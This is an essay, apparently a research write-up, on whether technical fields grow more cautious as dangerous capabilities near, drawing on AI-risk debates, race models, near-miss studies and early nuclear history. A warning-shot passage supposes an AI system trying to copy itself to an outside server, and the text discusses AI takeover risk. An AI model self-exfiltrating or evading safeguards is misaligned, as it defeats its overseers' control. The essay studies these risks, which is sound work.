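# Do technical communities grow more cautious as dangerous capabilities approach?

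## What is the claim that caution will grow, and what would count as evidence?

People who work on hazardous technologies often assume that a field becomes more careful as its work becomes more dangerous. This assumption matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers disagree about how much danger lies ahead and how soon. If AI developers will take more care once the danger is close, their relaxed attitude today is a poor guide to their later behaviour, and strict rules can wait. Otherwise, waiting could be a very serious mistake.

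The claim is that as a dangerous capability comes near, the people building it will see the danger and will slow down, test more or restrict access. Caution here means giving up speed, money or results to lower the chance of serious harm. A capability is "near" when the technology approaches a dangerous-capability threshold, the point at which it can do a specified kind of serious harm, whether or not anyone defined that point beforehand. For the claim to hold, people must both see the danger and act on it in time. A field that triples its safety staff the year after a disaster has grown more cautious, but too late to support the claim.

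### Why people might react in time

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert made the general case for expecting people to react to a coming disaster. He argued that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug. Schubert thought that most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

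He saw two causes of this "sleepwalk bias". First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. Second, forecasters don't clearly separate predictions (what they would bet on) from warnings (what will happen if nobody acts). A warning does little to motivate people when everybody knows that somebody will act, so an unconditional prediction of disaster may be more likely to prompt action, which then makes the prediction false.

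Schubert did not claim that people always wake up. The bias was one reason for less pessimism, which other reasons might outweigh, and he noted that optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. After readers replied with the First World War, the lifeboats of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis, he added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
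- Nobody can be sure that it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
- People can observe it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out.
- Conflicts or free-riding stand in the way of a response.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

This list limits the scope of his argument. Schubert himself named artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, as a possible example of a hard-to-observe danger. Competing companies and states could easily create the conflict.

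Writers on AI make a more specific version of the claim, that small failures will come first and researchers will learn from them. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "quite annoying machines" would arrive long before belligerent ones, and expected to see new security risks well in advance. The AI company Anthropic has expressed a related hope that the danger would become obvious once AI systems were more capable.

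Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the idea at length in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. He estimated a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would correct the underlying cause instead of making a superficial fix and releasing the system again. He also doubted that rivalry would make developers reckless, since extinction would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. Much of his argument depends on gradual progress. He guessed that the chance of doom would be 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though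 he trusted this number even less than his others.

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, gave a more guarded account a week later in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that failure to make AI systems try to do what people want would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. His figure was no higher because he counted several "saving throws", or separate chances for things to turn out well. One was that people would decline to build systems that destroy what they value, and he gave this chance more weight the clearer the evidence of danger. In 2019 he found the evidence unclear, so the indifference of most researchers did not trouble him much. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) summarises his view that people who are not worried now may still worry when human-level AI is closer. But he conceded that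 the saving throws are correlated, because a society too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail to agree not to build such systems.

The boldest version came about five months later, in Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. Shah used game theory to argue that all developers should settle on caution, because racing a little faster gives each one slightly more power at a slightly higher risk of extinction, which is a bad trade. Readers asked him what would happen after a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that makes a danger hard to dismiss. Shah replied that if the warning shot created common knowledge that building AGI ran a substantial risk of destroying the world, he expected developers not to build it until they had solved the safety problem.

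One reader asked why AI companies would behave better than the fossil fuel industry, given large profits, disagreement among experts and disasters that seem tolerable given the benefits. Shah answered that climate change barely affects energy executives personally, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. That difference is real, but it helps only if AI executives believe a catastrophe could happen. Shah also said in the exchange that conversations with AI governance researchers had just made him less optimistic about overcoming race pressure, the incentive to cut safety because a rival may get there first.

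Shah's evidence for researchers' good habits is also weaker than it looks. He told AI Impacts that when people noticed AI systems were unfair to some groups, a great deal of research into fairness followed, but companies kept deploying the systems. He thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. They may have been right, but the example only shows that a field studied a problem, not that it would stop because of one. Shah also believed that the people who build self-driving cars are very safety-conscious because the risks are so visible. In response, a reader pointed him to the investigation of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. By that reader's account, its engineers had programmed the car not to take evasive action after detecting an imminent collision.

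### Why there may be no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that people will see the danger in a way that lets them act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces.

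A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. It is poor evidence of fire compared with smoke under a door, but everyone in the building knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce only evidence like the smoke, and never an alarm. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, people could conclude either that general AI was closer or that Go was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expected people to be able to dispute each later milestone in the same way, right up to a working general AI.

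Yudkowsky also argued from history that researchers judge the distance to a breakthrough by how hard their own work feels, and that work at the frontier always feels hard. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

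Fermi did change his mind. Three months before his reactor ran, he knew how to build it, while physicists outside the project had no way of knowing. The story supports part of the optimists' claim, that the builders see what is coming, but the builders had little time to act, and everyone else had less. Shah and Yudkowsky probably differ mainly on how much time builders are likely to have.

Yudkowsky's last argument, which he called the law of continued failure, is about action, and history can test it more directly. He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not reform after thieves expose a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have set things up that way. By the same reasoning, no threshold will suddenly make people competent, and a field that neglects a distant danger will go on neglecting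 it when it is near.

The smoke experiment may be limited evidence about scientists, because its subjects were students with a few minutes to react, whereas scientists have journals, conferences and years. A reader of the essay also observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, so a field could choose a somewhat arbitrary signal in advance and practise its response. AI companies later tried something similar with written capability thresholds. AGI is also an unusually vague target, whereas researchers can at least try to test whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. These objections don't answer the law of continued failure, which would apply to clear and unclear signals alike.

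Shah has since moved to Google DeepMind, where he leads work on AGI safety, and the emphasis of his position has shifted. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accept that developers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. Their plan still relies on approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in capability relative to inputs such as computing power, so that testing can expose mistaken assumptions along the way. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, so capability could grow smoothly relative to inputs and still leave people only months to respond.

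In December 2025 Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he still expected to see problems coming. He also advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic". He said that they do care, but that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. A change made for safety can interfere with any of them, he said, and a company can manage only a few such changes at a time. This account is less optimistic than the one he gave in 2019.

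### Stated caution, costly caution and five questions

Both optimists in the 2019 interviews named the kind of evidence that could change their minds. Shah mentioned historical case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies, and Christiano mentioned watching how institutions solve comparable problems. Such evidence is useful only if we distinguish what people said from what they gave up.

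Evidence that caution is growing should distinguish stated caution (warnings, principles and promises that have not yet required the speaker to give anything up) from practiced caution (delays, stopped work, restricted access or diverted resources that an outsider can observe). Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a sports fan who loudly insists that his team will win but backs down when someone offers him a bet. People naturally talk about a danger more as it comes closer, so stated caution could climb steeply while laboratory work continues unchanged. Anyone who counted both kinds together would then mistake the increase in talk for an increase in care.

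Stated caution still has some value. If people stay quiet for fear of looking foolish, a public warning from a respected scientist makes it easier for the next one to speak. Some promises can also be tested later. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply a safeguard or to stop if a named capability appears. The company gives up little by publishing this promise but may have to give up a great deal to keep it, so the evidence that matters is what it does when the capability arrives.

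Six bodies of experience bear on the claim. They are nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another), gain-of-function virology (experiments that can make viruses more transmissible or more harmful), heritable editing of the human germline, mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and the conduct of frontier AI labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. The same five questions apply to each:

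1. What did people stop or delay?
2. Who imposed the restraint?
3. When did it come, relative to the threshold?
4. What did it cost?
5. What ended it?

What a case is evidence for depends on who became cautious. A moratorium stops a kind of research across a whole field, and the field may agree to it or a government may impose it. A pause temporarily stops some work by one organisation or funder. If officials shut down research over the researchers' objections, the case supports Schubert's view that people react to visible danger, but not the claim about technical communities.

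If the claim is true, a field will show more restraint when it is close to a dangerous capability than when it is far from one. A field that held back while the danger was hypothetical but went ahead once the technique worked would be evidence against the claim.

It is easy to overstate how much a company gave up for safety. A company may delay a product because it was not ready, or because there weren't enough computers to run it, and describe the delay as caution. Only the delay caused by safety concerns should count as evidence, and outsiders often have to estimate how long that was.

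The fifth question needs the most care, because there can be good reasons to stop being cautious. If experiments show that a feared organism cannot survive outside the laboratory, scientists who then drop their precautions are behaving as careful people should. But dropping them because a rival is ahead or a funder is impatient, without having learned anything new about the danger, counts against the claim. The same distinction applies to abandoned promises. Shah told Wiblin that a few years earlier some safety researchers had wanted to put more writing about AI alignment into models' training data, but that opinion has since moved towards filtering it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include more of this writing would have been right to break that promise.

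The reasons people give for relaxing are not enough to show whether evidence persuaded them, since anyone under pressure has a motive to cite evidence. It helps to check the order of events and to ask whether the new findings would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain. An absence of accidents is weak evidence when the feared event is rare. If the chance of disaster were 1% each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one.

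### The trouble with famous cases

The six cases are a small sample, and nobody chose them at random. They are well known because they involved an explosion, a public quarrel or a scandal. An experiment that a scientist thought of, found alarming and quietly dropped leaves almost no record, so the famous cases may understate how often people hold back. Risky work that went ahead without debate and happened to do no harm is just as easy to miss, so the cases may also overstate caution. A reader of Schubert raised this problem in 2016, arguing that a proper test of sleepwalk bias would need a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, which is very hard to assemble, whereas anyone can list disasters that people averted or failed to avert. Successful prevention also tends to look like a false alarm afterwards, as Y2K does to many people now. The cases are not independent either, since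 scientists in the later ones knew about the earlier ones and sometimes tried to copy or avoid them.

Another difficulty is that thresholds are often clear only in retrospect. In 1939 Fermi was three years from a chain reaction, but he thought it probably could not be done. Each case therefore requires measuring both the actual time left before the threshold and the time the people involved believed they had. A physicist who carries on because he mistakenly thinks the danger is fifty years off would count against the claim that builders will see the danger and slow down, and so would one who carries on knowing it is months away. But only the second shows what builders do once they have seen the danger.

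## Why might caution rise or fall as a dangerous capability comes near?

As a dangerous capability comes near, researchers understand the hazard better, but they also have more money and reputation at stake, longer experience of risks that came to nothing, and sometimes a rival close behind. Some of these changes should make a field more careful and others less. Each should produce a different pattern of restraint, so the historical cases can help show which ones matter.

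### Better information and lower expectations

The simplest reason to expect more caution is that people learn more about the hazard. When a capability is distant, researchers can only estimate its dangers from theory. Later they have a virus, a reactor or a model to test, and if the tests confirm the danger, a researcher who wants to stop can show the results to colleagues and funders. Standard investment theory also gives a reason to expect caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly, so a rational investor will often delay an irreversible step that may fail.

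Evidence can also reassure people. If information drives caution, we would expect people to restrict experiments that produce alarming results, then loosen those restrictions once tests show that the hazard is smaller than they thought. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes calls by AI company leaders in September 2026 to slow frontier development. The leaders may have been responding to better information, although their calls are evidence only of stated caution.

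Psychologists have found that people become more pessimistic as they get closer to learning a result. In 1996 James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez published three studies of how students predict their own results. In one, college students estimated their starting salary at the beginning and end of the spring term. Only final-year students lowered their estimates, and the drop came from those looking for work straight after graduation. In another, students predicted their score several weeks before an exam, just after sitting it, and as the professor handed back the papers. Their predictions were too high at first, then more realistic, and finally too low. The remaining study found that students with low self-esteem lowered their predictions more readily when they expected an evaluation.

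In the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), Shepperd's explanation for the students' lower predictions was that a bad outcome is less unpleasant when people expect it. This gives a reason to expect gloomier forecasts, but no reason to expect safer work. The students could no longer change their scores when the professor returned their papers, so a lower prediction protected only their feelings. Scientists who braced themselves in the same way would sound more worried just before a dangerous test but still run it on schedule. The comparison is also limited because the students knew when their results were coming, whereas Fermi in 1939 had no idea how near the chain reaction was.

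### Why control gets harder and risks start to look normal

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that good information about a technology's harms tends to come too late. Early on, a society can easily change or drop the technology, but it doesn't know what those harms will be. By the time they are clear, so many jobs, investments and other technologies depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, economies relied on them.

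If Collingridge's dilemma applies to research, early restraint will be easy but often aimed at the wrong hazard. Late restraint will be better informed, but will tend to be narrow or short, or to come from outsiders with less to lose. When governments began to consider limiting gain-of-function virology, for instance, laboratories were already funded and experiments were under way. The dilemma is weaker for a single experiment, which a scientist can cancel on the day, than for an industry with customers and debts. People can also prepare for it. Collingridge wanted them to choose technologies they could change later, and a company that makes an if-then commitment is trying to set the conditions for stopping before stopping becomes hard.

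A group's own standards can also slip. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept departures from their own safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her main case, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was the American space shuttle. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but engineers investigated, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When it happened again, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In January 1986 a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

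Vaughan did not think the engineers were reckless. They had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before, which makes the process hard for insiders to notice. Unlike the people who lived through them, she saw near-misses less as escapes than as signs of a catastrophe to come, according to Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail to*.

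If Vaughan is right, a field's written rules may stay the same while the exceptions grow, and they will grow fastest where people repeat a risky step many times without harm. This is a problem for optimists such as Shah, who hoped that gradual progress would give developers many survivable failures to learn from, because developers could also get used to those failures.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this idea in experiments on near-misses, which they define as events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In a second set of studies, everyone received the same data on the chance of failure, but only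 some participants read about earlier near-misses. Those participants felt safer and chose riskier options, although the extra information had not changed the odds.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near-miss involving a flood or a hurricane. Outside an experiment, people aren't told the true odds, so surviving a risk is some evidence that it is small. Calmer behaviour therefore isn't always a mistake, but it is one when people treat an escape as proof of safety and forget how much luck it took.

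People can also describe the same near-miss in two ways. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for industrial safety professionals, calls a near-miss "resilient" when people believe that good work prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when they believe that luck did. Experiments quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) found that people who see an event as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger. Virologists could credit either good work or luck when a laboratory infection spreads no further. The experimental results predict that they will usually relax unless somebody persuades them that they were lucky.

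### How a close rival reduces caution

All of these mechanisms can operate in a field with only one team. When two or more teams compete, people may neglect a hazard even if they understand it perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) demonstrates this with a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe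 victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. The rival then has two options:

- **Stay behind.** The leader wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtake.** To get the higher score, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It wins, and can expect almost *s* − Δ.

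The rival gains by overtaking whenever *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader takes more care than Δ/*e*, it loses the race to a less careful team. The most care it can take without being overtaken is therefore *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its safety to 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. The rival has no reason to try, because staying behind has the same expected payoff (0.5 × 0.2). If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader lowers *s* to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. The table gives the leader's safety level for other combinations.

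| Lead (Δ) | High enmity (*e* = 0.8) | Medium enmity (*e* = 0.4) | Low enmity (*e* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

In the formula, the leader's caution depends on how close its rival is, not on how near the teams are to success. Two teams ten years from the goal would behave exactly like two teams a week from it if the lead and the enmity were the same. In real cases, then, we should expect a leader to become more careful if it pulls away on the final stretch and less careful if it sees a rival catching up. The usual example is the fear of a German atomic bomb during the Manhattan Project.

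The model also shows a gap in Shah's argument that a shared danger would restrain rivals. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, yet the teams still take enormous risks. Shah's conclusion holds only if enmity is low. At *e* = 0.1, for example, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Whether a shared danger would restrain AI companies therefore depends heavily on how much each would mind if a competitor succeeded safely.

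More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that risk for teams whose capabilities are set by chance. If the range of possible capabilities is as wide as *e* and every team knows every capability, their formula gives a two in three chance of disaster with two teams and five in six with five. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the chances are one in two and four in five. The risk is lower in this case because no team can tell whether cutting corners would win the race.

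The model simplifies a lot by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, that all the teams agree on the odds, and that none of them learns anything along the way. Teams choose their safety levels once and can't stop, wait for better safety research or accept a regulator, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than competition allows. The model also assumes a definite finishing line. An essay in Lawfare objects that military competition in AI has no such line, and that rivals copy advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up the rivals too. If second place is worth almost as much as first, enmity in the model's sense is low and the pressure to cut safety mostly disappears.

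### When better information or safer technology fails to help

Economists studied close races before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that competitors in a patent race try harder as the gap between them narrows, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these older models leave out the risk that research could cause a disaster for everyone. Greater effort won't necessarily reduce safety, but it will if safety work needs the same people or computers.

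Robert Trager, a political scientist, and several co-authors have since relaxed some of the assumptions in the 2013 model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the team with the best score is likely but not certain to win. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a team's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader's chance is about 65% at a decisiveness of 6 and more than 99% at 50. When decisiveness is close to zero, teams don't cut safety because they would gain almost nothing by it. When it is extremely high, the leader's choice follows the earlier formula, min(1, Δ/*e*).

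Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology gets nearer. It is low early in development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once researchers can see the remaining steps. Teams would therefore be expected to be careful while success depends on luck and to start cutting corners when the route is clear. This is the most direct theoretical challenge to the claim that caution grows with proximity. It also implies that caution will fall when researchers become confident that the project will work, which may be well before they can build anything dangerous.

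Better information about rivals has mixed effects in the same model. If two states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they discover that they are level, both may cut safety drastically. In one illustration, compared with letting each state know only its own capabilities, publishing everyone's lowered the expected risk when decisiveness was below about 6 and raised it above that. A field nearing a threshold is likely to learn more about the hazard and the competition at the same time, and the two can have opposite effects on caution.

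Making the technology safer can also fail to reduce the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe attribute this to risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become safer. Suppose a state can deploy a modest weapon with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 50% chance, and chooses the modest one. If researchers reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 20%, the state may switch to it, raising the overall risk from 5% to 20%. After the switch, further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk. A related model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computing power for developers can help or harm safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing.

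*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a close race is not always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, will leave a risky technology alone until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls when that state catches up.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won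 or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

These results suggest that people in a race may pay more attention to their rival than to the danger, but I would not rely heavily on the results to predict a laboratory's behaviour.

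The players risked only their own winnings rather than a shared disaster, and the researchers looked at race position only after their planned tests had found nothing.

### Whether a shared danger can stop a race

Models of AI competition differ on whether a large enough danger would make rivals slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would not, because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor whoever caused it and so doesn't affect whether moving first is better than moving second. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies also race to build AGI above a certain market size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

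*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, countries choose between racing and pausing, and can regard ruin as worse than losing to a rival. Once the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a country's best response is to pause. Under some conditions both countries would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep it. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back reduces the total danger or leaves it under someone else's control.

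Fudenberg and Koh give the clearest account of how caution could change with the level of danger. In their model, two firms constantly choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

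Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. Both firms race if it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth one firm gets from its own racing, unlimited racing by both firms is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is. Between these values, either outcome can last. For example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

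In the middle range, a firm can't bring about the better outcome by slowing down on its own. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it keeps racing even though the difference is tiny.

This model offers the best theoretical support for rising caution, since firms that came to believe the hazard was much higher would slow down out of self-interest. But in the model, if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Secrecy can also make restraint harder, because the longer a firm can hide a new model before releasing it, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

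*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how competition between AI labs affects the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than either figure. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, which removes much of the benefit. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so the model can't show whether labs would grow more careful towards the end. They would have reason to, because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

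### When a warning shot should make a field more careful

A warning shot should raise caution if people agree they were lucky, competitors draw the same lesson, and there is still time and some way to act together. Many incidents will not meet these conditions.

The near-miss experiments suggest that how people interpret an incident matters as much as how severe it is. Suppose that an AI system tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails. Developers can reasonably take some comfort if a safeguard stopped it, but they should be alarmed if it failed only because a password happened to have expired. They may still treat both events as harmless. An incident that kills people is harder to dismiss, but even then developers may blame a particular fault, repair it and carry on. Risk compensation could make them bolder after the repair than they were before.

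In a race, the effect of alarm also depends on the size of the leader's lead. If a warning shot convinces teams in the 2013 model that a disaster is worse than they thought, the value they assign to it might fall from 0 to −1. This doubles the difference in value between winning safely and a disaster, which has the same effect as halving enmity. With *e* = 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.4 then raises its safety level from 0.5 to 1, which is complete safety. A leader with a lead of 0.1 raises its safety level only from 0.125 to 0.25, which still leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

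This improvement depends on the rival's beliefs. If only the leader takes the warning seriously, it still can't take more precautions than before without being overtaken. A warning that frightens only the most careful company may therefore change very little. This is one reason why common knowledge, which Yudkowsky thought AI would never provide, is so valuable. It is also why an outside authority that can bind every competitor may be able to impose restraint when alarmed competitors cannot restrain themselves.

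An incident can speed up a race, because it may reveal how capable a rival has become. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led the United States to give new priority to its own delayed programme. A serious accident at one AI lab could prompt its competitors to check their safeguards, but they could also learn from it that the lab has built something they haven't.

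Timing limits what even a clear warning can achieve. While a field is small, people can change course easily, but they may not believe that the danger applies to their own work. Companies that already have customers, debts and a capability far ahead of their safety research may believe the warning, but each may be unwilling to accept the losses from stopping.

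## Did nuclear physicists grow more careful as the bombs came within reach?

Nuclear weapons are the earliest of the six cases, and some physicists saw them coming years ahead. The atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission), first exploded in July 1945. The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, followed in November 1952. The people who built them worried about losing a race to an enemy, about accidents in their own work, and about what their own governments would do with the bombs. They grew more cautious about some of these dangers and less cautious about others.

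### Hiding fission from Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and those neutrons split more nuclei, a lump of the right material could release enormous energy. Szilard knew this could make a bomb, and in 1936 he gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which material would work. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium and published the result almost immediately.

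The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how Szilard then tried to stop physicists from publishing anything that pointed towards a chain reaction. A bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and J. Robert Oppenheimer in California had each independently seen that such a reaction might be possible.

Fermi wanted to publish. He and Szilard both thought they were being conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down a dramatic possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions. In March 1939 they met with Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, who sided with Szilard, and Fermi accepted the majority's decision.

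Joliot-Curie's team refused to withhold its results, which was enough to defeat the plan. The team published in *Nature* on 18 March, and on 22 April reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a secret project. Ord thinks that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since both wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle because he believed that open science was essential to world progress.

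Szilard had more success the following year. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent Szilard a paper on turning ordinary uranium into what we now call plutonium, and asked whether to keep it secret. Szilard asked him to delay publication, and the paper did not appear until 1946. The physicist Gregory Breit also organised a voluntary system in which American journals sent papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The system came too late to stop a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium.

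Scientists gave up credit for important discoveries by taking this precaution, and they did so five years before the first bomb. It may also have hindered the German bomb effort. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and relied instead on scarce heavy water, whose supply the Allies then sabotaged. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite and the Germans apparently missed it, so Fermi's paper might not have helped them either. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

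None of this slowed the research. In August 1939 Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. He wanted American physicists to publish less and work faster because he feared a German bomb. The episode supports the optimists' belief that experts can recognise a danger early and act on it, but these experts acted to protect a lead.

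### A reactor in the middle of Chicago

Fermi's team planned to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a forest outside Chicago. When a labour dispute delayed construction there, Fermi proposed building it in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed without asking the university's president. Compton wrote in his memoir that the president could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

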